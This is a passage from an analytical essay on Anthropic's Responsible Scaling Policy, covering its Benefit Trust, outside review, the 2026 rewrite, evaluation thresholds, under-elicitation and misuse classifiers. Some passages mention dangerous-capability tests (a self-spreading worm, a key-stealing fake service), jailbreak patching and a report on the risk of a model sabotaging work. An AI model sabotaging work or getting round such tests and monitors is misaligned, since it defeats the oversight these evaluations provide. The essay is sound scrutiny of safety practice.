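Stein-Perlman later dropped his suspicion of a clause that lets Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. A commenter explained that the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees break its rules, but a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs that right. Stein-Perlman then heard from an independent person that the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He called this good news, though he hadn't verified it. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement or let someone he trusted read it, and he was concerned that the Trust hadn't replaced two trustees who had left.

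The Trust was also slow to use its power over the board. Obsolete noted that, according to *TIME*, the Trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

The stockholders' power over the Trust drew new attention when Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) reported on a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried thinks this power makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. He expects the trustees to "back off" if investors really dislike a plan.

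Stein-Perlman had made nearly the same prediction, as a criticism. He was right about the structure, though his title went too far. The Trust can push Anthropic in a safer direction as long as investors don't mind very much. It is least dependable when safety would cost them a lot, which is when the policy would most need defending.

### Outside evaluators and internal reports

The month he wrote about the Trust, Stein-Perlman also complained that AI companies weren't really using external evaluators. When Anthropic rewrote its policy that October, he suggested that a more ambitious version would include strong third-party auditing.

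Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he knew of nobody who could do a third-party audit, and called it "a fabricated option" for the time being. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had denied having such a role. Anthropic had promised to seek comments from outside experts and was paying for new evaluators to get started. Stein-Perlman answered that METR was keen to try auditing. METR had said that its earlier work with companies was confidential and that it hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation, and Anthropic could fix both problems by giving METR models before release and letting it publish what it found. He added that an auditor could also examine security.

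Someone from METR then agreed with part of each argument. They said METR was short of staff and couldn't promise to test every leading company's models at short notice. But they said companies' reluctance to give access and share information was a bigger obstacle, especially for work that needs few people, such as reviewing a testing plan or having one METR employee observe from inside a company. They thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but could find nobody to provide it. METR had an interest in the answer, but it was also the organisation Hatfield-Dodds had cited as unable to help, so its reply counts heavily against his argument.

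The policy included one regular outside check. About once a year, Anthropic would commission a reviewer to assess whether it had followed the main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. The reviewer could confirm, for example, that the two executives had received a report on a model's safeguards, but wouldn't judge whether they were right to accept it.

In May 2024 Anthropic announced that employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but asked why the detailed rules weren't public, and again suspected that they would look weak. Hatfield-Dodds answered that what mattered was whether the company followed the rules, and that publishing internal documents takes time and invites misreading.

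Stein-Perlman mostly withdrew the insinuation. He accepted that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies, and proposed that an outside auditor could read the rules and report any concerns. This only slightly weakens his similar inference about the Trust. As he noted in that post, the trust agreement is a legal document that determines who has power over whom, so its exact text matters more than that of most policies.

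Anthropic has since addressed this complaint. In March 2026 it posted updated reporting rules that add more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Staff can now report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member receives any report about that officer's conduct.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 removed the policy's central commitment, Anthropic's promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. As GovAI explains, the company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the industry. About six months earlier, Stein-Perlman had written in AI Lab Watch that strong security was costly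 and that companies would probably abandon their plans for it.

In exchange, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for its safety work, which Anthropic describes as public but not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company is going ahead. Researchers at GovAI at first disliked the rewrite but warmed to it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still objected that the company would be "grading its own homework".

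Karnofsky defended the revision by saying he had always seen the original policy as a first attempt, open to change. He also argued that the old promises had become harmful. He saw no plausible way to reach the next level of security within about two years without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed it, though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He addressed the question of what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, answering that this revision had taken a year of effort. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits and not presume that loosening a promise is bad.

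Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before needing it. But he thought the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for people to trust Anthropic and for AI companies to coordinate. He wanted Anthropic to write "intending" instead of "committed".

His best evidence was how Anthropic's employees had talked about the policy. Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the document. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supported the rewrite, conceded that many employees, himself included,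 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he thought this deserved criticism.

Karnofsky is right that the procedure allowed the change, and Anthropic followed it. But Anthropic's promises still held until it amended them. People decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it based partly on what its staff told them, and by Karnofsky's account he was pushing for the change from February 2025, a year before the public heard of it.

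Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. These are the main differences in who checks what:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too |
| When the board and the Trust hear | Before Anthropic goes ahead | Promptly after the two executives approve a Risk Report |
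| Outside views on substance | Anthropic seeks expert comments, not necessarily before it decides | Full review if a model can automate AI research and the public report has major redactions, or whenever the Trust asks |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | About once a year |

The Trust gained the most from these changes. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic can't choose a reviewer without its approval. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything in the report. They can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. This is much closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for than anything in the 2024 policy.

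METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a start on the same idea, and they weaken the claim that no outsider could do the job. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had almost no experience of outside review beyond a partial pilot, which covered one of four kinds of threat. He also expected trouble finding impartial reviewers, since many employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may later donate to them. A review of a written report is also a weaker check than the independent testing Stein-Perlman wanted, because the reviewers work largely from evidence the company gathered. The reviewers can't veto a report either. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it, and the two executives have already approved it by then.

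## Whether Anthropic followed its own policy

In 2024 and 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had done things its safety policy forbade, had not done things it had promised, and had declared models safe enough on evidence that didn't show this. The last kind of failure is harder to call a breach when a company judges its own evidence. The complaint that came closest to accusing Anthropic of lying was wrong, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged the error.

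### The yellow line

The dispute was about the 2023 rule that a model needed ASL-3 protection if it passed 50% of a set of autonomy tasks. Anthropic described five tasks in an appendix. In one, the model had to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself between poorly secured machines. Anthropic meant each task to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

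In its 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic set the same mark, 50% of five tasks, but called it a "yellow line". Stein-Perlman took this to mean that the company had turned a binding threshold into an early warning without amending the policy. He acknowledged that the model hadn't reached the mark, so he wasn't alleging a dangerous release. He wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he would call Anthropic's account a lie, except that the staff he had explained the problem to seemed "to genuinely not understand it".

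Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company had kept the rule and only changed its name, which he agreed was confusing. Inside the company, he said, the "red line" was the dangerous ability itself, and the "yellow line" was the test score above which Anthropic could no longer rule that ability out. Crossing the yellow line was supposed to trigger the next safety level. Stein-Perlman didn't think this was a reasonable reading. He found nothing in the 2023 text that let Anthropic use its own judgement about a model that had scored 50%.

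Another commenter reread the text and concluded that Hubinger was "basically right". Anthropic had presented the five tasks as placeholders, so the threshold was best read as 50% of all tasks of that type and difficulty, with the five as a sample. On this reading, the yellow line in the Claude 3 report applied only to the sample, so Anthropic had never claimed that the original threshold was merely a yellow line. The commenter found the policy's language confusing too.

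Stein-Perlman apologised, kept the mistaken criticism in a footnote, and later wrote that he thought he had corrected it everywhere he had made it publicly. The appendix also says that Anthropic chose 50% as a "conservative" figure to leave a safety buffer, which is hard to reconcile with his first reading that 50% was itself the dangerous level. But the main text did use the word "defined", and he wasn't careless to take it literally.

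The commenter who corrected him also found a weakness in the test that the apology doesn't affect. A yellow line is useful only if a model reaches it clearly before the red line, and here both were at 50%. Suppose that a model can really pass 60% of such tasks, which puts it over the red line. To reach the yellow line it has to pass three of the five in the sample. If each task is an independent draw, the chance that it passes two or fewer is

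0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32.

So about a third of the time, Anthropic would find a model below the yellow line that was already over the red one.

Allowing ten tries at each task has the opposite effect. A model that succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of passing it within ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten tries will usually reveal the ability if the model is merely unreliable, but they don't help if it can't do certain tasks at all. In that case, the result still depends on which five tasks Anthropic picked. The commenter thought that Anthropic had either set a bad yellow line or considered its five tasks easy for their type without saying so.

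### The lapses Anthropic admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic also published a review of how well it had kept to the 2023 policy. Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading the text required.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.
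- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic said it had used the time to improve the tests. The missing elicitation is more serious, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is. The 2023 policy had called for elicitation techniques close to the best Anthropic had.

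Anthropic also played this lapse down. Its announcement said that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, and its updates page called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Stein-Perlman didn't believe this. Anthropic had written in the Claude 3 report that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model, and that better prompting and further training could greatly improve its abilities. An Anthropic employee then conceded in a comment on his post that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but said the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have pushed it past them. Stein-Perlman had already said he believed the model was that far from the thresholds, but he was right that Anthropic's public statement about under-elicitation was wrong.

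### The missing security list

Anthropic had promised to publish, after RAND's report came out, a fuller list of the ASL-3 security measures it had "implemented". It still hadn't done so when it replaced the policy in October 2024.

But Anthropic had set no deadline, and it didn't yet need to meet the ASL-3 standard. On the day of the rewrite, it published a description of 17 kinds of security control it planned to use, and said many were already in place. They included requiring more than one person to approve access to the model weights, and planting decoy weight files to expose intruders. The description covered much of what the promised list would have told an outsider, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding and didn't say which controls were already working. Calling this a broken rule would be an exaggeration, but readers in 2024 couldn't use the list to check Anthropic's security,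 which was presumably why Anthropic had promised it.

### Biology tests on Claude Sonnet 4

By June 2025, Stein-Perlman was focusing less on the policy than on the reports in which companies argue that their models are safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mainly for publishing test results, often strong ones, without explaining why those results indicate safety.

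Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard. It had concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for biological weapons. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic didn't say how it had decided this, what most of its test thresholds meant, or which tests the decision depended on. He called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but he pointed out that a model less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

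These are some of the results that Anthropic gave in the system card for the two models, the technical report that accompanies a release:

| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score with the model's help, relative to internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
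| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The virology tasks support Stein-Perlman best. On both, Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic had said it would need further evaluation. Yet Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". This is true, but the rule-out threshold is the relevant one for ruling out a danger. Anthropic ran other tests, so it followed its procedure, but these two didn't rule out the danger.

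The knowledge questions were one of the thresholds he called absurd, and it does look very high. A model exactly as knowledgeable as the experts would be expected to beat them on about half the questions, or 16 or 17 of the 33. Both models beat them on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern. The policy, however, is about helping people with only basic scientific training. (Anthropic also warned that human grading made the scores on this test unreliable.)

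The other was the planning trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. In a separate analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) couldn't tell where the thresholds came from. The upper threshold was five times the internet-only score, or 125%, so no model could reach it if scores can't exceed 100%. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but didn't explain whether this meant an average score of 80%.

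Anthropic was clearer in its card for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it said that an average of 80% would indicate ASL-3 abilities and that a score below 50% suggested people had got several key steps wrong. By that standard, Sonnet 4's 42% is fairly reassuring, though the graders had since updated their marking scheme.

Anthropic gave reasons for its conclusion, so Stein-Perlman went a bit too far in writing that it didn't say how it had reached it. The planning trial showed less help from Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4, and biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But these reasons are thin, because Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably weaker than the final one, and the margin of error was wide. Anthropic gave the score for participants using only the internet as 25%, plus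 or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 15%, the 42% scored with Sonnet 4's help would be 2.8 times as high, right at the edge of the acceptable range.

Anthropic didn't apply the thresholds mechanically. Opus 4's score of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic called acceptable, but Anthropic still decided it was too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. That was cautious, and to Anthropic's credit, but it means outsiders can't tell what score would have changed the decision on Sonnet 4.

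One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests are weak evidence of real usefulness because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. But the commenter couldn't see why, if so, Anthropic had treated one model as potentially dangerous but not the other.

Ho and Berg were also doubtful about what the tests measure. They thought a low score was good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high one was "highly ambiguous", because written tests don't measure laboratory skill or access to equipment. On balance they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in protecting Opus 4 as a precaution. They didn't pass judgement on Sonnet 4, but their reasoning makes its release harder to defend. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards when the company can't rule out a danger, and an ambiguous score isn't enough to rule one out.

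They also found that Anthropic reported more than any of the other seven companies they examined. It described ten biological tests for Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and gave more detail on each. As with the integrity page, the amount Anthropic had published partly explains why Stein-Perlman could find so much to criticise.

### Hacking and research tests

Anthropic said in the Claude 4 system card that its models didn't have catastrophically risky hacking abilities, and named two sets of tests as its main indicators. The first set tested attacks across several connected machines. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. The second set gave the model specialised attack software and used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet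 on all three networks. Stein-Perlman noted that the older model had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4's performance must have been high, and he found Anthropic's reasoning "very unclear".

Stein-Perlman was right that readers can't infer Anthropic's claim of safety from these results. But Anthropic didn't breach its policy on hacking, because the policy contained no hacking threshold, as the company acknowledged in the card.

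His main example for research ability came from the earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering problems made by METR, scored so that 0 matches the solution the model starts from and 1 matches a human expert's. On four of the problems, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, informally called Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the predecessor. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the new model's apparent gain.

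Anthropic had warned that "internal infrastructural differences" meant its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and said it hoped to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman assumed the real reason was that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allowed there might be a good explanation, but thought Anthropic should give it. Elsewhere he admitted that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that he hadn't looked into it. So the gap is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's number, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic missed half the model's ability. The Claude 4 card doesn't list RE-Bench among its autonomy tests, so it didn't settle the question.

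His last point concerns how many attempts a model gets at a task. In 2023, Anthropic allowed ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily until it succeeds much more often. By 2025, he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. When DeepMind recalculated its score on one such test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

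His description fits Anthropic's main software engineering test, which has 42 problems. The threshold was an average success rate above 50% over ten runs, which measures how often a single attempt works. A model that solved each problem on a fifth of its attempts would score 20%, well below the threshold. The 2023 rule counted a problem as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries, so the same model would have an 89% chance of passing each one. Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average, and it is quite possible that it would have passed 21, or half, under the old rule. Passing half would have had small consequences, because this test concerned only the checkpoint for software tasks and Opus 4 was getting ASL-3 security anyway.

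Stein-Perlman overstated the change for other tests. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported the best run on several AI research tasks, including one in which Opus 4 passed the threshold once but usually stayed well below it. It also allowed 30 attempts at the hacking challenges. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers over 30 attempts would have scored 0.81. Anthropic sensibly used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. That argument doesn't apply to programming, where people can often run the code to check whether it works.

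Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", since public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. He gave another example of Anthropic changing how it read a test without explaining why. In the Claude 3.7 card, Anthropic had said that LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, had become too easy to be used for ruling out ASL-3. In the Claude 4 card, it used the test again and didn't mention its earlier assessment.

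Stein-Perlman commented under a copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on another forum that he didn't know what followed from the post's argument. He didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or decisions much in practice. This seems too pessimistic about Anthropic, which had changed its safeguards for Opus 4 a few weeks earlier, partly because of such results.

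### Safeguards against misuse

Once Anthropic accepted that Opus 4 might be dangerous, it had to show that its safeguards worked and could no longer rely on low test scores. The plan it had published in October 2024 relied on classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones as they appear. Slower, more thorough monitoring would catch some of what the classifiers missed, and staff would patch newly found jailbreaks.

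In August 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic's safeguards a fairly good review. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "and especially Anthropic" had set out reasonable plans and published decent evidence that their protections were "pretty robust". He didn't think this amounted to a full and valid safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. He had been much more critical of the biology tests two months earlier. He was also more critical of DeepMind, which had revealed almost nothing about its safeguards, and of xAI, whose claims he found dubious.

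But he considered misuse by ordinary users a relatively small and tractable problem. He worried more about stolen weights and about models that pursue their own goals. He thought the companies' plans for dealing with such models were so weak or vague that the companies would claim to be in compliance "even if they're being unsafe". If he is right, outsiders will learn less and less about whether Anthropic's models are safe by asking whether it has broken its policy.

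### Ruling out danger in 2026

Anthropic has acknowledged that it is still difficult to show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Some of the evidence was already subjective in 2025, when Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague and all four said no.

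This time Anthropic supplemented its judgement with a published report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain the risks from misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. The sabotage report addresses similar questions without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. This is a better response to uncertainty than insisting that the tests are clear, as Anthropic more or less did with Sonnet 4.

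Anthropic has also stopped making the claim about biology that Stein-Perlman found weakest, at least for its stronger models. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and applies ASL-3 protections. It still has to rule out that the model can help with novel weapons, a higher threshold that it revised in May 2026.

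Anthropic still clears some models by comparing them with others. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic notes that the model is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy. The comparison is sounder than it was in 2025, when Opus 4 might itself have been over the relevant threshold, so being weaker than Opus 4 didn't show that Sonnet 4 was below it. If Anthropic is right that Opus 5.5 is safely below the higher thresholds, then being weaker than Opus 5.5 is some evidence that Sonnet 5.5 is below them too.
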